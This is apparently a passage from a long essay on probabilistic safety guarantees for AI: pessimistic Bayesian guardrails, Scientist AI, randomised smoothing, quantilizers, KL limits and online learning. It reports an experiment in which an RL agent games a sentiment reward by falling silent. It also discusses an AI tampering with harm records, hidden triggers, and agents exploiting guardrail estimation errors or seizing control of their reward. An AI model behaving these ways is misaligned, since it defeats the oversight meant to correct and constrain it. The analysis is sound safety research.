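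Therefore, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step. When it does, the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps is an upper bound on the true harm probability for every action at every step.

### Listening to one theory in 100,000

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a δ of 1%. The guardrail must then keep every theory with a posterior weight of at least 1 in 100,000.

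It can't safely ignore much more than that. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory has only one rival, and the two make different predictions only about the first observation. With the numbers above, the rival starts with a weight of 999 in 1,000 and gives 100% probability to a result to which the true theory gives 1%. If that result occurs, the true theory's weight falls to almost exactly 1 in 100,000. It never changes again, because the two theories make the same predictions about everything afterwards.

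The 1% covers the guardrail's whole lifetime, so it doesn't grow with the number of actions, but the limit C applies to each action separately. Over n actions, the total probability of harm is at most δ + nC. With C at one in a million, 10,000 actions raise this bound from 1% to 2%.

For catastrophes the numbers have to be far smaller. To keep the total risk below one in a million over a billion actions, a designer could set δ to one in two million and C to one in two quadrillion. The guardrail would then have to keep theories with a weight as low as 1 in 2 billion, and it could allow an action only if the probability of catastrophe was no more than C under every one of them.

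### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which of them add to its average payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, each with the same prior weight. The agent tends to choose the machines it expects to pay the most, and it learns about the hidden list from each payout. But a payout above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. The game also ends after 25 turns or if the guardrail blocks every machine.

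They compared guardrails over 10,000 games for several values of C. One guardrail had unfair access to the true list, and it almost eliminated deaths when C was small. At a C of 10% its death rate was high, which isn't surprising, since 25 turns at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no deaths at small values of C but many at larger ones.

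The pessimistic guardrail's performance depended almost entirely on α. It blocked little when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, and sometimes worse, with both more deaths and less reward.

The theorem gives no guarantee for much of this range. Each list has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so α must be below that for any guarantee and below about 1 in 102,400 for a 99% guarantee. When α was large, the estimates were still at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem required. But they were usually too low for machines whose true chance of exploding was 50%. The good overall record came from the safer machines, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the guardrail is when an action is dangerous.

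### What the weights have to mean

The posterior weights don't have to match any frequency. Nobody needs to believe that theories like the true one are right one time in 1,000, and two designers with very different priors can both have valid guarantees. δ has a more definite meaning, because it limits the probability, under the true theory, that the data are misleading.

The designer has to know a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight. If α assumes a weight of at least 1 in 1,000 but the true theory started at 1 in a million, the 99% guarantee no longer holds, even though every calculation looks the same. Underestimating the weight only makes the guardrail more cautious.

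The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so the safe choice is to set α using the smallest starting weight of any theory that the guarantee should cover. Some priors halve a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A theory 1,000 bits long then starts at about 10^(−301), and a δ of 1% requires an α of 10^(−303). Such a small α can still rule out false theories if the data distinguish them from the true one. Even a false theory that starts with nearly all the weight falls below the cut-off after about 2,000 observations that each favour the true theory by two to one.

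The guardrail also needs the right definition of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. While the recording system works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If an AI system tampers with the records, the false records favour the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that pessimism can help before that happens. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

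This still assumes that some theory on the list represents harm itself. A forum post on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* acknowledges that getting the harm estimates would probably require a way to make a model reveal what it knows, the same unsolved problem that Matolcsi raised about ARC's plans. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

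### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory isn't on the list, the derivation fails at its first step, because the data don't come from any of the listed theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list with only two theories, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails by the same amount.

Suppose the first theory gives heads a probability of 70%, the second gives it 30%, and heads stands for harm. Each extra tail multiplies the second theory's weight relative to the first by 7/3. Once there have been 14 more tails than heads, the first theory's weight is below 1 in 100,000 and the guardrail drops it. The guardrail then puts the chance of harm at 30%, when the true chance is 50%. A fair coin is certain to produce such a lead eventually, and later an equally large lead for heads. The weights therefore swing back and forth forever, at times putting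 almost all the weight on a false theory.

A longer list makes this failure less likely. The theories could include every program that a computer can run, which would cover any world that follows computable laws. But a theory of the whole world would be extremely long, so its prior weight would be tiny, and nobody could do the calculations exactly. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial theories instead, much as people cautiously imagine what could go wrong without describing everything else. They list this as an open problem.

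### Untried actions and excessive caution

More data doesn't always make the guardrail less cautious, and can make it more so. Suppose a doomsday theory agrees with the true theory about everything observed so far but predicts that one untried action would destroy the world. No observation can change the ratio between the two theories' weights until somebody tries the action. If the true theory starts at 1 in 1,000 and the doomsday theory at one in a million, the doomsday theory may start below the cut-off. Once the data have eliminated the other theories, its weight is about 1 in 1,000, and the guardrail blocks the action permanently.

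This caution is sometimes right. A clean test record is no evidence against a hidden trigger that will make a model misbehave in 2032, and a guardrail that keeps the hidden-trigger theory won't treat the record as proof of safety. But the guardrail is just as cautious about a harmless new medicine. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories may wrongly classify safe actions as harmful however much data there is, and they have no bound on how much this would hamper an agent. One possible remedy is to let the agent watch a trusted mentor, whose actions provide evidence about what is safe.

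### Approximate weights

Exact posterior weights are infeasible to compute for any large list of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them, but note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the posterior.

This is because the guarantee depends on very small weights. Suppose a network moves 0.1% of the total weight from one theory to others. The average probability of harm changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if that theory was the true one and had a weight of exactly 1 in 1,000, its weight falls to zero and the guardrail excludes it.

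A known limit on the error would solve this. If every estimated weight is within a factor of ten of the exact one, lowering the cut-off enough restores the guarantee but makes the guardrail more cautious. Without such a limit, the estimated weights are only scores. An agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail might also find the actions where the network's errors are largest, a danger that Bengio and colleagues mention among their open problems.

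### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

The guardrail is part of a broader programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

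The guarantee can be a proof covering every input, a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimated bound that converges as computing power grows. These provide very different levels of assurance. A convergent estimate may still be too low when someone uses it, just as the bound from the rule for independent observations can be too low before the true theory becomes the most probable.

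Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they could provide. An opaque simulator learned from data is near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. Specifications that hold in every possible world, and need no world model, rank highest. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody will achieve that kind of rigour for social phenomena.

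They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe within it stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a million steps. They also argue that any safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't establish how large ε is.

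Because human behaviour is too complicated to predict in detail, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying safety for each one. The guarantee then doesn't require probabilities for the behaviours in the set, but it does assume that people's actual behaviour falls within it.

### Sets of probabilities without weights

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others introduced in 2020, extends this approach to an agent's whole decision. The agent considers a set of probability distributions, works out each policy's expected value under the distribution least favourable to that policy, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Statisticians call a closed and convex set of distributions a credal set. Uncertainty about which member is right is called Knightian when the agent has no good basis for giving the members probabilities, as is the case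 here.

This weakens the requirement that the true theory be on the list. An agent that knows only that a coin lands heads between 30% and 70% of the time will assume 70% if heads means harm. The fair coin that caused problems for the two-theory guardrail lies within that range, so 70% is a valid upper bound even though nobody listed the fair coin as a theory.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines. The first paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%. The agent was given these ranges but not the exact rates, which could change at every turn. It always chose the second machine, which guaranteed a payout rate of at least 40%. It would keep doing so even if the first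 paid out more often for a long time, because an adversary might be controlling the rates.

The theory uses objects slightly more general than probability distributions. Each one assigns a policy with reward f the value λE[f] + b, where λ is a scale and b is an offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds to b the value they would have had, instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start.

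A second test shows how a bad prior can harm an agent that averages. One machine gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better machine occasionally deducts 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine gives rewards more often, but not to whether the world is risky. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy.

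| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the cautious agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times higher. It still had some catastrophes in dangerous worlds because it had to find out which machine was the trap.

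The pessimistic guardrail would also work with the wrong prior. A 1% weight on risky worlds, split between the two machines, gives the true theory a prior weight of 1 in 200. An α below 1 in 20,000 would keep the true theory in the set of plausible theories with 99% probability. A poor prior therefore does much more damage to a weighted average than to a maximum over plausible theories.

Aryal and colleagues tested only simple games without lasting states, and they say that extending the work to large problems is still an open question. Theoretical work on such agents continues in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

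### Scientist AI in 2026

Yoshua Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero published a safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). Scientist AI would estimate the posterior probability of statements written in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

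Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. This estimate averages over theories, so theories with little weight may barely affect it. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system stays silent, but under a theory with a weight of 1 in 100,000, the answer would certainly cause harm. The average rises only to about 1.001%, but the 2024 guardrail would block the answer if its cut-off included that theory.

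The main theorem concerns training instead. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm above a set limit. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In the theorem, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, and R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share.

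Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both factors should be small, because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 10,000 separate errors. If each has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the probability of all of them is 10^(−20,000). They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny probability in this example depends on it. If a single flaw in the predictor caused all 10,000 errors, the probability could be close to 1%. Nobody can compute either factor directly in practice, so the inequality doesn't yet give a numerical bound.

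The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's predictions, not by what would actually happen. A predictor could therefore match the posterior perfectly and still allow a hazard that the data never revealed. The safety case does not cover such errors, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The system is still under development.

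### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved away from its original plan for guaranteed safe AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under its first director, David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

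In late 2025 the agency stopped a competition to fund a team that would have developed AI systems for this purpose. The programme's leaders had expected to choose none of the applicants because they thought ordinary AI models would soon have most of the necessary abilities (ARIA, 2025). Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In a new plan from May 2026, she writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely (*Safeguarded AI*). The programme moved £18 million from training AI systems to building open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and other designs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*), and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

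The tools should still be able to express an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But security software is a much easier subject than the whole world, because many important claims about a program depend mainly on its code. Ammann expects that as AI agents do more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

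## Guarantees from a distribution the designer chooses

The pessimistic guardrail works only if the true theory is on its list, which nobody can check. A designer can avoid this problem by supplying the randomness. If a program adds random noise to an image or picks at random from a list of actions, its designer knows the probabilities, having set them. Randomised smoothing and quantilizers turn such probabilities into worst-case bounds.

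### Adding noise to an image

An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify a photo by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Adversarial training can't rule out attacks that nobody has tried, but randomised smoothing guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer.

The method works with any classifier f. For an image x, a program makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the category that f is most likely to give:

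g(x) = the category c with the highest Pr[f(x + noise) = c].

Let p_A be the probability of that category and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

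Suppose σ is 0.5 and f returns "bus" for 90% of the noisy copies. The other categories share the remaining 10%, so p_B is at most 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is at most −1.28. R is then at least 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attacker could change 100 pixel values by 16 each, and g would still return "bus".

### The worst classifier that fits the evidence

An attacker who changes the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so f receives many of the same copies as before. The density ratio between the clouds has no upper limit, so the simple bound of K times the test risk does not apply. But the ratio is large only in regions where copies from the old cloud rarely fall.

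Jeremy Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that would suffer most from the move, among all those that answer "bus" on 90% of the original copies. It turns out to be one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. If the image moves by a distance s, the probability that this classifier answers "bus" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and it reaches 50% at a distance of 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well.

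The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers networks too complicated to analyse. R is also the largest radius provable from this information, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer beyond R.

The bound holds for each image separately, including images an attacker has chosen, so it requires no assumption about the distribution of images in deployment. It is calculated from p_A, which describes how a fixed program behaves under noise that the designer specified.

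### Sampling error

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the designer has to estimate it. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common category, then 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. They allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be false.

Even if f gives the same answer on all n copies, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ at 0.5, this bound limits the radius as follows.

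| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A thousand times more work makes the radius only two and a half times larger. But if the designer lowers the chance of a false certificate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion and still uses 100,000 copies, the largest radius falls only from 1.91 to 1.77.

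Smoothing only requires showing that f's most likely answer has a probability well above one half, and a moderate number of samples is enough to do that with near certainty. Tests for rare catastrophes, by contrast, have to measure tiny probabilities.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Their smoothed classifiers correctly classified and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls.

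Later methods cleaned up the noisy copies with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to handle the noise and classify the image. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average than that of the diffusion methods, and it took 85 times less computation to run.

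The amount of computation required is still the main obstacle. A tight certificate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends certificates to models that answer questions about images, but describes that much sampling as impractical for large models, so it studies how the radius shrinks with fewer samples.

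Several recent methods avoid most of the sampling, but this makes their probabilities less dependable. Lin and colleagues treat the network as roughly linear near the image and calculate how noise would affect its answer, which was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that the certificates remain valid, but their confidence interval covers random draws from the approximate distribution, so the result also depends on how closely that distribution matches the network's real behaviour. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the radius in one run, but the predicted radius is a bound only if there is a limit on how much it can overestimate the true one.

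In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. Their test approves or rejects each image, and they guarantee that at most 5% of future images will be approved after an attacker has changed the answer. At a radius of 0.14, the test certified 56% of ImageNet images with 51 runs each, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs.

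The 5% is an average over future images and over the sample used to set up the test. That sample has to represent the images the system will receive, so the guarantee again depends on the deployment distribution. The mistakes could also all fall in one category. If street signs made up 5% of the images, the test could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no noise and instead builds networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If one category leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it, and this conclusion involves no probability. The largest network, with 2 billion parameters, correctly classified and certified 41% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 and 22% at a radius of 1. Ordinary smoothing reached 56% at the smaller radius in Zargarbashi and colleagues' test,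 so complete certainty still comes with somewhat lower accuracy.

All these certificates guarantee that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same category 75% of the time. Smoothing would certify its answer for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified as the wrong category. Rotating an image may also move it far outside the radius, although people would see little difference. The same limit matters for catastrophic risk because a convincing document from 2032 would differ from a test prompt by more than slight noise.

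### Choosing at random among good actions

Quantilizers choose actions using randomness that the designer specifies. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them in a 2016 paper because an agent that maximises an imperfect goal may find extreme ways to achieve it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a crash.

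A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the distribution of actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under γ, and picks one of them at random with probability proportional to γ.

Let S(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If it keeps the action, S(a) = γ(a)/q, because the kept actions had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1. If it drops the action, S(a) = 0. An action on the borderline may be only partly kept, which gives a value in between. So S(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

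sum of S(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) · c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution. This is the density-ratio bound with K = 1/q, except that the designer sets K instead of guessing it.

If q = 1% and one base action in a million is catastrophic, setting c to 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for the rest gives a risk of at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000. The risk reaches this limit if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%. If a catastrophic action ranked first, a maximiser would take it every time.

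The bound holds for all non-negative cost functions at once, including those that count harms the designer never thought of, so nobody has to write down the cost function. No other method that obeys the bound can achieve the goal better on average, because the quantilizer already gives the best actions as much probability as the bound allows.

A simple program can get the same protection by drawing 100 actions from γ and taking the best. The chance that any given action appears among the 100 draws is at most 100 times its probability under γ.

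### Unsafe base distributions and long sequences

The factor of 100 is exact, but the base risk is an empirical claim. To keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a billion with q at 1%, the designer needs a base risk below one in 100 billion. If γ describes what people do, no record of human behaviour is long enough to establish this. If the base risk is 1% or more, the bound is at least 100% and provides no guarantee.

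MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of all base actions gain 100 units and half lose 100. The gains and losses cancel out on average, but the bound counts only the losses, which average 50 units across all base actions. With q at 1%, it permits an expected loss of 5,000 units. No action can lose more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out an agent with a badly chosen goal losing 100 units every time.

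Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer types a 20-character command one key at a time, and each time chooses from the best half of the base distribution. Each keystroke is harmless and at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the complete command can be 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. A disastrous command that the base distribution would produce once in a million attempts could then appear every time.

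Treating the whole command as one action brings the factor back to two. For an agent that acts for years, the designer would have to rank whole lifetimes of actions in the same way. This keeps the bound but limits the agent to doing as well as the best 1% of lifetimes under γ, whereas choosing separately at each step would let small improvements build up.

### A looser limit for language models

Developers of chatbots use a related idea. They start with a base model that has learned to predict human text, then train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. To stop the model drifting into strange behaviour, they penalise its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. For a trained policy π and a base policy β,

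KL(π‖β) = sum of π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of the agent's actions, measured in nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% never raises a probability by more than a factor of 100, so its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A KL limit does not imply the quantilizer's limit on each action, because it applies only to the average and allows a few actions to become far more likely. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is catastrophic, a KL limit of 4.6 nats permits a catastrophe risk of up to about 38%, while the quantilizer's limit permits at most 0.01%. With a KL limit of 13.8 nats, the agent could choose a catastrophic action every time.

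KL divergence does protect against actions that the base policy would never take. If β(a) is zero, giving action a any probability makes the divergence infinite. Other measures lack this property. For example, if training could move at most 1% of the total probability, the agent could still move that entire 1% to a catastrophe that the base policy never risked.

### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

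The protection depends on the choice of β. A designer would like β to be a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of careful people. In practice, it is a model that has learned to predict those people, and it may assign some probability to actions they would never take.

Suppose careful people would never take some disastrous action, but the model assigns it a 1% probability. The model still counts as a good imitator, because the people's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people. An agent can therefore be close to a good imitator without being close to the people being imitated. Quantilizers have the same problem. With q at 1%, a disaster that has a probability of one in 1,000 under the model could become a 10% risk, even though the people themselves posed no risk.

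Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the gap persists even for an ideal learner. Their imitator assigns a starting weight to every computable theory of how the trusted people behave, and halves that weight for each extra bit in the theory's program.

Any theory that fits the people's past behaviour can be amended with a clause under which they act to get nearly the highest possible reward once some event E happens. As with the guardrail's doomsday theory, no data can distinguish the amended theory from the original until E happens. If the clause takes Δ bits to write, the amended theory's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Since the same clause can be added to every theory, the imitator must assign a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a switch to reward-seeking after E. An agent that makes this switch therefore has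 a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

Δ depends mainly on how long a description the reward and the event need, not on how long the agent will act or how safely the people behaved. If Δ is 100 bits, the agent needs a budget of 69 nats for its whole lifetime. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats each, which would look like very close imitation.

More training data helps very little, because it can only rule out events that have already happened, and some simple event nearly always remains. Michael Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

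The theorem shows that a policy with nearly the highest reward can satisfy the KL limit, but not that such a policy is dangerous. For that claim, Michael Cohen and colleagues rely on separate arguments that a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so they looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

### A teacher who stops talking

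In the experiment, the open model Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's design made it impossible to exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

When allowed 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. These rewards added up because many empty replies fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing to say nothing used almost none.

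The agent did the same thing less consistently with 10 nats. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and rated the original model's teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Michael Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from real people. This is a judgement about human conversations, since nobody measured the agent's distance from real people.

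The experiment was small, with seven training runs, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. The agent's behaviour was rude but not catastrophic. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it shows an agent using up a modest budget to switch a good imitator into behaviour that probably almost never appeared in its human examples.

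### Imitating only what every plausible theory allows

Michael Cohen and colleagues' remedy uses the same set of plausible theories as the pessimistic guardrail. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory in the set assigns to it. Suppose a person would choose action A 70% of the time and B 30% under one theory, but A 60% and B 40% under another. The imitator then chooses A 60% of the time and B 30%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10%.

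If the set contains the true theory of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any limit on the first also limits the second. The remedy also works for quantilizers. If γ(a) never exceeds the people's probability of taking a, then γ(a)/q never exceeds 1/q times that probability, so the original bound holds relative to the real people.

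The agent may need help often at first, but a theorem from earlier work on this imitator shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so the requests become rare over time. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start, but Michael Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant theory.

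## Online learning, where the weights need mean nothing

Michael Cohen and colleagues' imitator is safe only if its set of theories includes the true one. Online learning, the study of programs that make repeated decisions and see the result after each one, offers guarantees without that condition. They hold for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary, and the weights they use don't have to estimate anything. These guarantees are the strongest formal case against Matolcsi's claim that a worst-case guarantee needs meaningful probabilities.

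### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a learner follows one of N advisers in each of T rounds. After each round, it finds out how much it would have lost by following each adviser, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow it.
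3. Multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

If η is √((8/T) ln N), the learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

√((T/2) ln N),

a bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to Freund and Schapire. This excess is the learner's regret. With 100 advisers and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.061, so an adviser that loses a full unit forfeits about 6% of its weight. The regret is at most about 152 units, or 0.015 per round.

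The proof, which textbooks such as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) give in similar forms, follows the sum of all the weights, W. Let ℓ be the learner's expected loss in a round, which is the weighted average of the advisers' losses. The update multiplies W by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this factor is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Since W starts at N, after T rounds with a total expected loss of L,

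W ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

But W can't be smaller than the best adviser's own weight, which is e^(−ηB) if that adviser lost B in total. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A larger η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the bound above.

This derivation does not depend on where the losses come from. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) notes that the expectation covers only Hedge's own random choices and that the bound holds for every sequence of rewards. So Hedge, like a quantilizer, relies on randomness that the designer controls. If an adversary could predict which of two advisers the learner would follow, it could make that adviser lose 1 and the other lose 0 in every round. Over T rounds, the learner would lose T, while the better adviser would lose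 at most T/2.

### Why the weights are not beliefs

Hedge's update looks like Bayes' rule, which the pessimistic guardrail uses to revise its credences over theories. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls the updated weights a posterior distribution, though its bound holds whatever events occur.

But Hedge's weights depend on how many rounds the learner plans to play, which shouldn't affect a credence about which adviser is better. Suppose one of 100 advisers has lost 50 units more than another. If the learner planned for 10,000 rounds, the worse adviser has about 5% of the other's weight. If it planned for a million, η is ten times smaller and the figure is about 74%. The evidence is the same in both cases, and both sets of weights give a valid bound.

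The advisers don't have to be any good either, because Hedge guarantees only that the learner does almost as well as the best of them. If the best adviser loses 9,000 units in 10,000 rounds, the learner can lose up to 9,152 under the bound.

### Calibration without knowledge

Even calibrated forecasts, which look much more like probabilities than these weights do, need not mean anything. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast, which seems a natural test of whether the forecasts mean anything. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can pass this test on any sequence of days without knowing anything about the weather.

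The forecaster has to randomise. If Nature could predict each forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 percentage points from the observed frequency of rain on the days it was issued.

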